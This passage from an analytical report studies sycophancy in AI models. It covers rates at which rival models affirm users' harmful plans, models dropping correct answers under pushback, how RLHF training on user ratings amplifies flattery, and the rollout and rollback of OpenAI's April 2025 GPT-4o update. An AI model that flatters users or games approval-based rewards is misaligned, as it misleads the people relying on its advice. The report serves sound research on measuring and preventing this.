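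The push of a suggestion is the amount by which it reduces this lead. The suggested answer becomes more probable than the model's own only if the push is greater than the lead. Suppose the old version gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested answer, B, a probability of 20%, so its lead is ln(3), or 1.10. The new version gives them 80% and 10%, a lead of 2.08. If the user's suggestion has a push of 1.5 in both versions, the old one switches to B and the new one doesn't. A test that only counted changed answers would show an improvement, although the push is the same as before and will still change the new version's answer whenever its lead is below 1.5.

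### Models from rival companies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They used three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply from the discussion site Reddit or a newspaper-style advice columnist
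- 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors asked whether they had behaved badly, and whom the community had judged to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature

On the advice requests, humans affirmed users' actions 39% of the time. The tables in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Science* article, give rates between 77.2% and 94.3% for the 11 models, with an average of 87.4%. The models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did, a gap of 48 percentage points. The *Science* article reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which, taken literally, would mean a rate of only about 58%.

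The 49 is therefore in percentage points, and it is close to the average of the figures for the three sets, which are 48, 51 and 47. Only the 48 comes from a real comparison with human replies. The researchers chose the Reddit posts because the community had condemned them, which fixes the human rate at zero, and they report no human rate for the harmful actions.

These rates also exclude replies that took no clear stance, which made up 57% to 86% of the models' replies to the advice requests and 68.5% of the human ones. Counting all replies, humans explicitly affirmed the user about 12% of the time and the models 11% to 40% of the time. Most models still affirmed users more often than humans did, but two did so at roughly the same rate.

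How replies are counted can determine whether a new version seems better. Among replies to the advice requests that took a clear stance, GPT-4o affirmed the user in 91.3% and GPT-5 in 90.9%, which looks like no change. As a share of all replies, explicit affirmations rose from 19% to 39% on the advice requests but fell from 15% to 4% on the harmful actions. Both counts are incomplete, because a reply that helps with a bad plan without commenting on it may encourage the user as much as an explicit affirmation does.

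The 11 models resembled one another far more on everyday advice than on harmful actions. Among responses that took a clear stance on the harmful actions, the share that affirmed them ranged from 21.6% for a Qwen model to 70.7% for DeepSeek's. A user would have gained little by switching companies for advice on an ordinary dilemma, but perhaps a lot for advice on a dangerous plan. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the ranking is out of date, but the similarity between rival models probably still depends on the kind of request.

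### Whether rivals fail on the same questions

Two models that each endorse half of all bad plans may endorse the same half or opposite halves. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the overall rates, so they have to compare the models' answers question by question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In the second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

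*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, after allowing for accuracy and other features, coming from the same company added only about 2 points of agreement in the first set and 7 in the second. Changing company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper found no public statement connecting them.

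Shared errors weaken the protection that users get from asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

These tests measure knowledge rather than sycophancy, but Yao and colleagues help explain why rival models might share sycophancy as well. They tested 13 checkpoints, which are saved stages of training, from five families of openly available models. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the question, and gave it more weight when it came from a professor than from an unreliable speaker. This deference seems to come from the text that models first learn from, and rival companies' collections of text probably overlap a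 good deal.

Dropping a correct answer because the user objects has a different origin. Yao and colleagues found little of it in the base models but found it in every checkpoint that had gone through later training, even though the developers used different methods. The models were small by current standards, so the largest commercial ones may differ.

Rival companies also seek the approval of much the same people. Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with 2,405 participants, in which some people received a reply supporting their side of a personal conflict and others received a reply telling them they were wrong. People rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in two of the three experiments were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Those who received supportive replies also became more convinced that they were right, and 10% to 28% less willing to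 make amends.

The choices that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined show a weaker preference for agreeable responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared full support with full disapproval, while most pairs of real responses differ much less.

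The preference also depended on who was choosing and how. When a user made an invalid moral claim, people on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. In a five-country dataset that researchers designed to capture diverse values, people slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Companies that gather ratings in similar ways are therefore likely to produce models with similar habits, some of which a company may avoid by gathering ratings differently.

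### How much agreement to expect

Two models can agree often without sharing any habit. If both are usually right, they will usually give the same answer. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warn that any measure of excess agreement depends on a baseline, the amount of agreement that the researcher would expect from independent models. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of questions that two models get right, the simplest baseline for right-or-wrong results is:

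expected agreement = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)

Two models can agree more often than the baseline without sharing a habit, because some bad plans are harder to catch than others. For example, if each model warns against 70% of bad plans, the baseline is 58% agreement (0.49 + 0.09). But half the plans might be obviously bad, with each model warning against 95% of them, while the other half are tempting and each model warns against only 45%. Models that respond independently to each plan will then agree on 90.5% of the obvious ones and 50.5% of the tempting ones, or 70.5% overall. If a tester finds 70.5% agreement in this case, the difference in difficulty accounts for all of the agreement above the baseline.

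Jo and colleagues applied this idea to updated versions of the two datasets behind *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When they accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. This doesn't prove the models are independent, because they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, and questions in a blind spot shared by every model would look hard.

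They demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which seemed hardly correlated with one another. The correlation appeared when they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the similarity in the larger dataset is real, because the models clustered by who had built them and not by which subjects they were good at, but they left the question open for the smaller dataset.

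The 33% baseline for shared wrong answers has a similar weakness, because it assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If they attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the errors, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option 54% of the time, only 6 percentage points below the observed 60%.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This is weak evidence that the models think alike, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, scored as 1 or 0, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who each toss a coin to choose between 40% and 60% would have errors correlated at 0.96 if half the events happened. The values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which Spiro uses to conclude that the three models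 act almost like one, are therefore an unsuitable baseline.

The right baseline depends on what the tester wants to know. To find out whether companies' training has made their models alike, it makes sense to allow for difficulty. A user who wants a second opinion needs the plain rate of joint failure, because it makes no difference to them whether the second model failed due to its training or due to a tempting plan. In the example of the two models, if one endorses a user's bad plan, there is a 51% chance that the other will too, compared with 30% if all the plans were equally tempting.

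### A checklist for measuring uniformity

Small tests will miss most of the differences described here. With 100 replies in each of two conditions and an endorsement rate near 50%, chance alone typically shifts the difference in rates by about 7 points, as much as the average effect of a user profile. With 1,000 replies in each, chance shifts it by about 2 points. Sending the same messages in every condition reduces the noise further.

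| What to vary | What to keep the same | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Message, version, settings and memory | How often a second verdict matches the first, message by message |
| Memory: none, the user's own profile, someone else's profile, a long conversation | Message and version | Change in inappropriate agreement, for each group of users as well as on average |
| The user's openness to disagreement | The claim and the facts | Inappropriate agreement at each level of openness |
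| Language | Meaning of the message | The verdict on the plan, graded by speakers of the language |
| Business instructions and personality setting | Message and version | Change in verdict, not in tone |
| Version, with its exact name and date | Messages and settings | Endorsements as a share of clear stances and of all replies, and the lead and push where probabilities are available |
| Company | Messages, both everyday and high-risk | How often both models fail on the same message, then the excess over at least two baselines |

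## Working out what correlated failure costs

One doctor in ten might have a habit of telling people what they want to hear, or a new model version might have a one-in-ten chance of having that habit. On average, the same number of people get bad advice in both cases, but the actual number can vary more with the model. This wider spread can multiply the expected harm by ten or leave it unchanged, depending on how harm adds up across people and whether they ask anyone else.

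### The average and the spread

Suppose *N* practitioners serve equal numbers of people, and each has a probability *p* of having the habit. This probability reflects what an assessor knows before finding out how a new incentive or round of training has worked. Let *r* be the correlation between any two practitioners in having the habit. It is 0 if they acquire the habit independently and 1 if either all of them have it or none do. The intraclass correlation used earlier is different because it compares two patients of one doctor.

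Each practitioner scores 1 if they have the habit and 0 if they don't. The share of people who meet the habit is the average of these scores. Each score has an expected value of *p*, so the average does too. This holds even when the scores are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

Correlation does affect the variance. Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of scores has a covariance, a measure of how much they move together, of *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). To get the variance of the average, add up *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances and divide by *N*²:

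variance of the share = *p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *r*]

This example uses 10 million people and a *p* of 0.1. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average.

| | 10,000 independent practitioners | 10,000 practitioners, *r* = 0.05 | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number who meet the habit | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
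| Standard deviation | 30,000 | 671,000 | 3 million |
| Chance of more than 2 million | almost none | about 9% | 10% |
| Chance of more than 5 million | almost none | less than 0.01% | 10% |

For the correlated practitioners, the last two rows assume that the shared pressure varies smoothly, following a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1). With the single model, there is a 90% chance that nobody encounters the habit and a 10% chance that all 10 million do.

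A correlation of only 0.05 makes the standard deviation 22 times as large as it would be for independent practitioners. Replacing these correlated practitioners with a single model multiplies it by only another 4.5. A mild shared incentive is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. Suppose every hospital adopts the same patient survey, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will tempt doctors to please patients. If the survey is harmless, 3.3% of doctors pick up the habit, and if it is tempting, 16.7% do. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 10% and *r* is 0.05.

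Adding practitioners soon stops helping. As *N* grows, the term 1/*N* approaches zero and the variance approaches a minimum of *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *r* at 0.05, the share who fail varies about as much among 10,000 or 10 million doctors as it would among 20 independent ones.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, derived the same floor for AI models that trade in financial markets. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its fair value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could reduce it only to 0.010. The result shows that a floor can be high in practice, although we can't estimate *r* for flattery from trading decisions.

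The "one model" column is a worst case. If the habit appears with only one user in ten, the average and the standard deviation both fall to a tenth of the table's figures. Having several models on the market also narrows the spread, though not by much if the models resemble one another. With four equally popular models and an *r* of 0.5, the standard deviation would still be about 2.4 million.

### Choosing a value for *r*

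An assessor will often have to use a rough estimate of *r*. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would give a standard deviation of between 950,000 and 1.6 million if used as *r*. These correlations are probably too high for this purpose, because the shared outcome of each event inflates them.

The same value of *r* can come with very different risks of disaster. In the table, a correlation of 0.05 comes from pressure that varies smoothly, and there is less than one chance in 10,000 that over half the public meets the habit. Suppose instead that doctors usually act independently, but there is a 5% chance that a single national guideline decides the matter for all of them. The correlation is again 0.05, but the chance that everyone meets the habit is 5% of 10%, or one in 200. An assessor should therefore estimate *r* and also look for anything that could influence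 every practitioner at once.

Practitioners may also grow more alike if they consult the same chatbot. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Between October 2022 and February 2023, the human forecasts moved towards what AI models would later predict, but their general movement towards the truth could explain this shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, it ended a few months after the launch, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. It is therefore weak evidence that doctors or teachers who use chatbots every day won't grow more alike.

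### When harm grows faster than the number of people

If twice as many patients take a useless antibiotic, about twice as many will get a rash or an upset stomach. When harm is proportional to the number of cases, as it is here, the spread doesn't affect the expected harm, so an assessor only needs to compare the two values of *p*.

Some harms grow faster than that. Suppose a chatbot tells people not to worry about a symptom that they should have checked, and some of them arrive at hospital late and seriously ill. Hospitals can absorb a certain number of such patients, but beyond that each new arrival also delays treatment for others. A simple way to represent this is to let harm equal the square of the share of people who meet the habit. The expected harm is then:

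expected squared share = *p*² + variance of the share

When *p* is 0.1, the expected harm is 0.01 for independent practitioners, 0.0145 for practitioners with a correlation of 0.05, and 0.10 for one model. The model's expected harm is ten times that of independent practitioners, although both mislead the same number of people on average.

The square is only one possible curve, so an assessor who uses it should be able to justify the choice. If hospitals can cope with up to 2 million people having had the bad advice, the model has a 10% chance of overloading them, compared with 9% for the slightly correlated profession. If they can cope with up to 5 million, the model is more than a thousand times as likely as the profession to overload them.

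Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures, in which case a wide spread in that number reduces expected harm. A failure that affects everyone may make the news and bring help for its victims, while a million scattered cases may go unnoticed. If harm equaled the square root of the share, expected harm would be 0.32 for independent practitioners and 0.10 for the model.

### Second opinions

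Someone who doubts the first answer can ask elsewhere. The chance that both sources have the habit is:

chance that both have it = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The chance that both sources have the habit is 1% for two independent doctors, 1.45% for two doctors with a correlation of 0.05, and 10% for two copies of one model. If the first source has the habit, the chance that the second also has it is 10%, 14.5% and 100% respectively. A mild shared incentive therefore makes second opinions among doctors only slightly less useful, even though it greatly widens the spread of total harm.

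Two copies that share the habit may still contradict each other on a particular plan. A rival model offers more protection, but its failures may overlap with the first model's. With an *r* of 0.5, there would be a 55% chance that it shares the first model's habit.

These figures depend on people looking for a second opinion and being able to recognise a better one. A user who has just heard that the restaurant is a great idea has little reason to ask again.

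Some people keep asking until somebody says yes. A patient who wants an antibiotic and sees five independent doctors, each with a 10% chance of having the habit of giving in to such requests, has a 41% chance of finding one who will prescribe it. With five copies of one model, the chance stays at 10%, because either all of them have the habit or none do. The variety among practitioners that protects people looking for the truth therefore also helps people looking for approval.

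### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Farmers who plant a single variety of a crop, a monoculture, can lose the whole harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the term to many decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends it to systems that share parts, such as training data. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users fits the narrow definition, and rival chatbots may fit the wider one. However, much of the theory concerns hiring, where each successful applicant takes a job that others can no longer get, so an assessor has to check which results also hold for advice.

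Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result seems to contradict the finding that correlation does not change the average. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates itself or uses a shared algorithm that is more accurate, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the list the first firm used. If the second firm makes its own list, it assesses the remaining candidates independently and may find someone the algorithm underrated.

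Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing can reduce the total quality of the people hired, given two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top name on a list is still better, on average, than the second name on that list.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate list.

Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the firms' own lists that each firm would choose whatever the other did, yet both firms are worse off when they both use it.

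The loss is small in their numerical examples. In one case with three candidates, the total quality of the hires is about 4% lower than if both firms had used their own lists. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average quality of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, worked out the worst case in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

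The loss arises because the first firm takes a candidate away from the second. Advice usually works differently, because one user's good answer doesn't take one away from anyone else. If a shared model misleads 8% of people and the practitioners it replaces mislead 10%, the average person is better off with the model, however strongly its failures are correlated. An exception is when people who act on the same advice compete with one another. If everyone in a town followed a model's advice to open a restaurant, they could all fail, even if the advice would have been good for any one of them.

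Users' decisions also affect one another in financial markets. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI models traded one asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of AI traders rose. The researchers then gave every AI trader commentary claiming that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline.

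So agreement between the traders helped when their shared information was right and hurt when it was wrong. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using one model, because every AI trader also read the same misleading commentary. Traders using many different models might have believed it too.

### People whom every system fails

An average also doesn't show who gets the bad outcomes. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give the example of three firms and ten excellent candidates. Each firm wrongly rejects two of the ten, so the error rate is 20% whichever candidates they reject. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job offer. If the three pairs don't overlap, all ten candidates get at least one offer.

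Bommasani and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

For two advisers with the same *p*, the ratio equals 1 + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. When *p* is 0.1, the ratio is 1.45 if *r* is 0.05 and 10 if the advisers are copies of one model, which makes *r* equal to 1. For copies of a better model with a *p* of 0.01, the ratio is 100. The less often a model fails, the more a second opinion from the same model falls short of an independent one.

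Toups and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to commercial systems for recognising speech, facial emotions and sentiment in text. On one set of recordings of spoken digits, the error rates of three companies' systems were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If the systems had failed independently, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Some of that excess probably comes from recordings that are hard for any system.

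Improving one system did little for people whom its rivals also failed. When a system became more accurate, cases that both of its rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but, on average, only 10% of the errors it did fix. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its new version makes fewer mistakes even though these people hardly benefit.

Human experts can fail on the same cases even more than AI models do. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more. Two of each is a tiny sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that practitioners fail independently.

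However, the averages hid a difference by skin tone. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence would predict for patients with the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for those with the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. An assessor who estimates a single value of *r* for all users could miss a group for whom a second opinion adds almost nothing.

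Shared parts don't always produce shared failures. Bommasani and colleagues trained systems on either the same data or separate samples from the same source. The systems trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often, though their error rates were almost identical. But image classifiers that the researchers built on a shared general-purpose model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch. If two chatbots share a component, that is a reason to measure how often they fail together, because the shared component alone doesn't show this.

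The concern about repeated failure applies to advice better than Kleinberg and Raghavan's result does, because it doesn't depend on competition. But while a single job offer is enough to help a candidate whom every other firm rejected, a single honest answer helps a user only if they believe it over the flattering ones.

### What a fixed number of places changes

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) extends the hiring model to many firms and applicants, with fewer jobs than applicants. Each firm estimates an applicant's true quality with random error. Under monoculture, all the firms make the same error about an applicant, whereas firms that evaluate applicants separately each make their own.

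A shared error changes who gets the jobs but not how many people get them, because the firms still have the same number of places to fill and accept lower scores until they have filled them. When many firms judge applicants independently, a strong applicant whom one firm underrates will almost certainly impress another, so nearly all the jobs go to the best people. If the firms all use the same algorithm, some excellent applicants are rejected everywhere because of one unlucky score.

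But monoculture has advantages for applicants. Anyone who impresses one firm impresses them all, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Monoculture also reduces the benefit of sending out many applications, a practice that often favours people with more money.

Peng and Garg tested the predictions with models trained on US census data. In Texas, a market where five firms used different models picked better applicants than any of the corresponding single-model markets in 47 of 50 trials. In California, it did so in only 19. Their theory also requires very large errors to be rare. When such errors are common enough, a market of many independent firms can choose almost at random, because some firm will greatly overrate nearly any applicant.

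In Peng and Garg's market, an applicant needs only one high score to get a job. That rule is useful when a high score usually means a good applicant. A patient who asks several doctors for an unnecessary antibiotic also needs only one yes, but the doctor who gives it is making a mistake. Having more independent doctors to ask then makes it more likely that the patient gets the drug. The benefits of variety therefore depend on what people do with conflicting answers, and Peng and Garg's result supports variety in advice only for people trying to find the best answer.

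### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (April 2026), Hedden and Raghavan take a more favourable view of monoculture than Raghavan had earlier. They examine three objections to it, mostly in hiring. They reject the claims that it excludes more people and that it damages people's agency. They accept that it can waste information, but do not consider this decisive.

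Critics fear that when firms share one model, an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the runner-up at one firm can get the job at the next, because the top candidate is no longer available. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether firms share a model or use different ones.

A more careful version of the objection is that one algorithm may well be biased against a social group, but 90 different ones are unlikely to all be. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can miss out without being at the bottom of every list. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless, whether or not the firms share a list. Which system is riskier for a group depends on how common extreme bias is. Monoculture is certain to exclude a group if every available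 algorithm puts some group last, and can't exclude one if none does, though many separate algorithms still might.

They also consider whether monoculture is unfair because it leaves some people with no chance. They reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that candidates with different merits may not have equal claims to a job anyway. The same people also would not necessarily lose every year under a shared algorithm. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they still hire A and C, and B misses out again. If the firms had shared one ranking and reversed it, a different person would have missed out.

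**Agency.** Hedden and Raghavan conclude that considerations of agency count both for and against having every firm use the same algorithm. One worry is that people can't improve their prospects if every firm uses the same score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm takes account of things people can change, such as their education. The opposite worry is that a single algorithm encourages people to game it by raising their scores without becoming better candidates. But applicants can also game a firm's algorithm when every firm has its own.

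**Information.** Hedden and Raghavan grant that many independent evaluators know more between them than one evaluator of the same quality. They set three limits on this advantage:

- Human evaluators make correlated errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.
- Firms that can profit from finding overlooked talent will look for it. Citing the work on the price of anarchy, Hedden and Raghavan note that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the result is at least half as good as the best possible.
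- A single system can combine the judgements of several algorithms.

In their view, perhaps the most compelling version of this objection is that if everyone follows the same recommendations, nobody may try the alternatives. For example, if the better of two treatments happens to do badly in its first few uses, people who share all their information may abandon it for good. If they belong to separate groups, one group may have better luck and keep using it.

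Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, shared information makes society more likely to miss the better option. If one group has a 20% chance of settling on the worse treatment, the chance that five separate groups with the same starting information all do so is 0.03%. The advantage of separate information persisted in simulated hiring, where firms have to try many candidates because they can't all hire the same one. The gap may be narrower in practice, since online platforms deliberately experiment and some people ignore recommendations.

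### Advice has no fixed number of places

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their reply about exclusion relies on the number of jobs being fixed. They contrast hiring with film awards, where every ceremony can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more people. They leave medicine to future work.

Advice is like the film awards in this respect. If a model wrongly encourages one user, that doesn't free up an honest answer for the next. The model can mislead all 10 million users or none of them. If *p* is 0.1, the average number misled is still 1 million, so removing the limit doesn't by itself make monoculture worse for people who ask only once. It does harm people who ask twice, because their chance of getting only bad advice rises from 1.45% with the slightly correlated doctors to 10% with the model.

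Their argument from market forces is also weaker for advice. A firm that hires an overlooked candidate benefits from that person's work, and an awards ceremony that copies the others loses its audience. But a developer whose chatbot gives correct but unwelcome advice may lose users, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated replies higher when those replies took their side. Competition can then make rival models more alike in siding with users. Competition is more likely to help where the buyer can check results, as a hospital might when choosing a system for its doctors.

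Gaming also differs between doctors and a model. A patient who finds the right words to get an antibiotic from one doctor has to start again with the next, whereas a phrase that makes a model agree will tend to work on every copy, and users can share it. The point about human error, however, applies fully to advice. If doctors overestimate how much a refusal will hurt their ratings, they will tend to give in together, and a profession of 10,000 may offer much less protection than its size suggests.

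### How much better a model has to be

A model and the profession it is compared with will rarely have the same *p*. Let *q* be the model's chance of having the habit. If harm is proportional to numbers and people ask only once, the model does less expected harm whenever *q* is below *p*. If harm grows with the square of the share, or if what matters is that a second opinion also fails, the model has to meet a stricter standard:

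*q* < *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

This form assumes a large profession, so that 1/*N* is negligible. With *p* at 0.1, the model does better than independent practitioners only if its chance of having the habit is below 1%. That threshold rises to 1.45% if the correlation between practitioners is 0.05, and to 2.8% if it is 0.2. Underestimating the correlation therefore makes the standard for the model too strict.

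An assessor who tests for a particular habit and finds little sign of it can lower *q* for that habit, but only for the users and languages the test covered. Habits that nobody has thought to test for keep the same *q*.

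## How fast a habit spreads through one model, and how fast it can be withdrawn

The harm from a habit of pleasing people also depends on how long they are exposed to it. A model learns the habit in training and may carry it over to tasks where nobody rewarded it. The habit then reaches users when the developer releases the new version. These steps happen at different speeds. A release to hundreds of millions of people can take two days, and restoring the previous version can take one. Noticing a habit and finding its cause often take much longer, and users may resist losing a model they have grown attached to.

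### How training multiplies a habit

Without some limit, reinforcement learning could push a model into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the standard version, training looks for the policy that maximises:

average reward − *b* × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number *b* is the strength of the pull towards the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build on the known solution to this problem. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/*b*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For any two responses the rescaling cancels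 out, which leaves a simple rule for the odds of one against the other:

new odds = old odds × exp(*d*/*b*)

Here *d* is the first response's reward minus the second's. Suppose a model has only two possible replies and starts by giving the flattering one 20% of the time. The odds of flattery are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If *d*/*b* is 2, training multiplies those odds by exp(2), about 7.4, which gives 1.85. The model now gives the flattering reply 65% of the time.

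In the savings example from earlier, a small difference in reward is enough to make agreeable answers much more common. When user ratings made up half of the reward, the agreeable answer received a reward of 0.70 and the honest one 0.60, so *d* was 0.10. With *b* at 0.05, *d*/*b* is 2 and agreeable answers rise from 20% to 65%. When user ratings made up only a fifth of the reward, *d* was −0.14, and the same training would cut agreeable answers to 1.5%. Lowering *b* weakens the pull and so magnifies the effect of the reward, whichever answer it favours. Halving *b* in the first case would raise agreeable answers to 93%.

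The starting point matters too. If the model began by flattering people once in 1,000 replies, the same training would leave flattery below 1%.

The arithmetic is the same as for a habit spreading through a profession, with *d*/*b* in place of *s* × *t*. At the rate A grades spread at Harvard, a rise from 20% to 65% would take 25 years. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update four weeks after the previous one, though OpenAI may have started work on it earlier.

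### When training makes sycophancy worse

A real model chooses among an enormous number of replies. Shapira and colleagues divide them into those that agree with a user's false belief and those that don't. They prove that training makes agreement more likely on a given question if, and only if:

average of exp(reward/*b*) over agreeing replies > average of exp(reward/*b*) over correcting replies

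Each average weights replies by how often the starting model gives them. When *b* is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition depends on whether agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. When *b* is small, a few very high scores can outweigh the average.

For example, suppose every correcting reply gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0 and the tenth gets 4. Correcting replies get more on average, 1 against 0.4. Suppose also that the model agrees 20% of the time before training. If *b* is 10, training lowers that to 19%. But if *b* is 1, agreement rises to 37%, because training heavily favours the rare replies that get 4. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect sycophancy to fall.

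The rewards often come from people's choices between pairs of replies, which a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With *b* at 0.2, this mild preference is enough for training to raise agreement from 20% to about 65%.

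Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are a particularly risky source of reward, because they come from the person who asked the question.

The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured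 agreement and fell on the others.

So on most of these questions, optimising for human approval would have made the model more willing to correct people, not more sycophantic. But the questions had clear right answers, which a reward model may identify more easily than good advice about a restaurant. The proof also assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, so the formula is more useful for understanding what makes a habit grow than for predicting its exact size in a commercial model.

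### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI assembled the update from several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. Besides the reward signal from user ratings, they included changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI then put the combined version through its usual review:

- Offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good.
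- In the A/B test, OpenAI's trial on a small number of users, people seemed to like the update.
- Safety evaluations mostly looked for harm that a malicious user could cause directly, along with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the release checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

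The A/B test was also weak because it judged the update partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn. The model could therefore be expected to do well on the test whether it had become more useful or more flattering. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the unease of a few testers.

What followed took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began releasing the update.
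- **Friday 25 April.** The release was complete. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* told users that the model was better at saving memories and solving technical problems, and that "subtle changes" made it more proactive. The notes didn't mention the new reward signal.
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April.** Staff monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software gives the model before each conversation.
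- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable while it switched.
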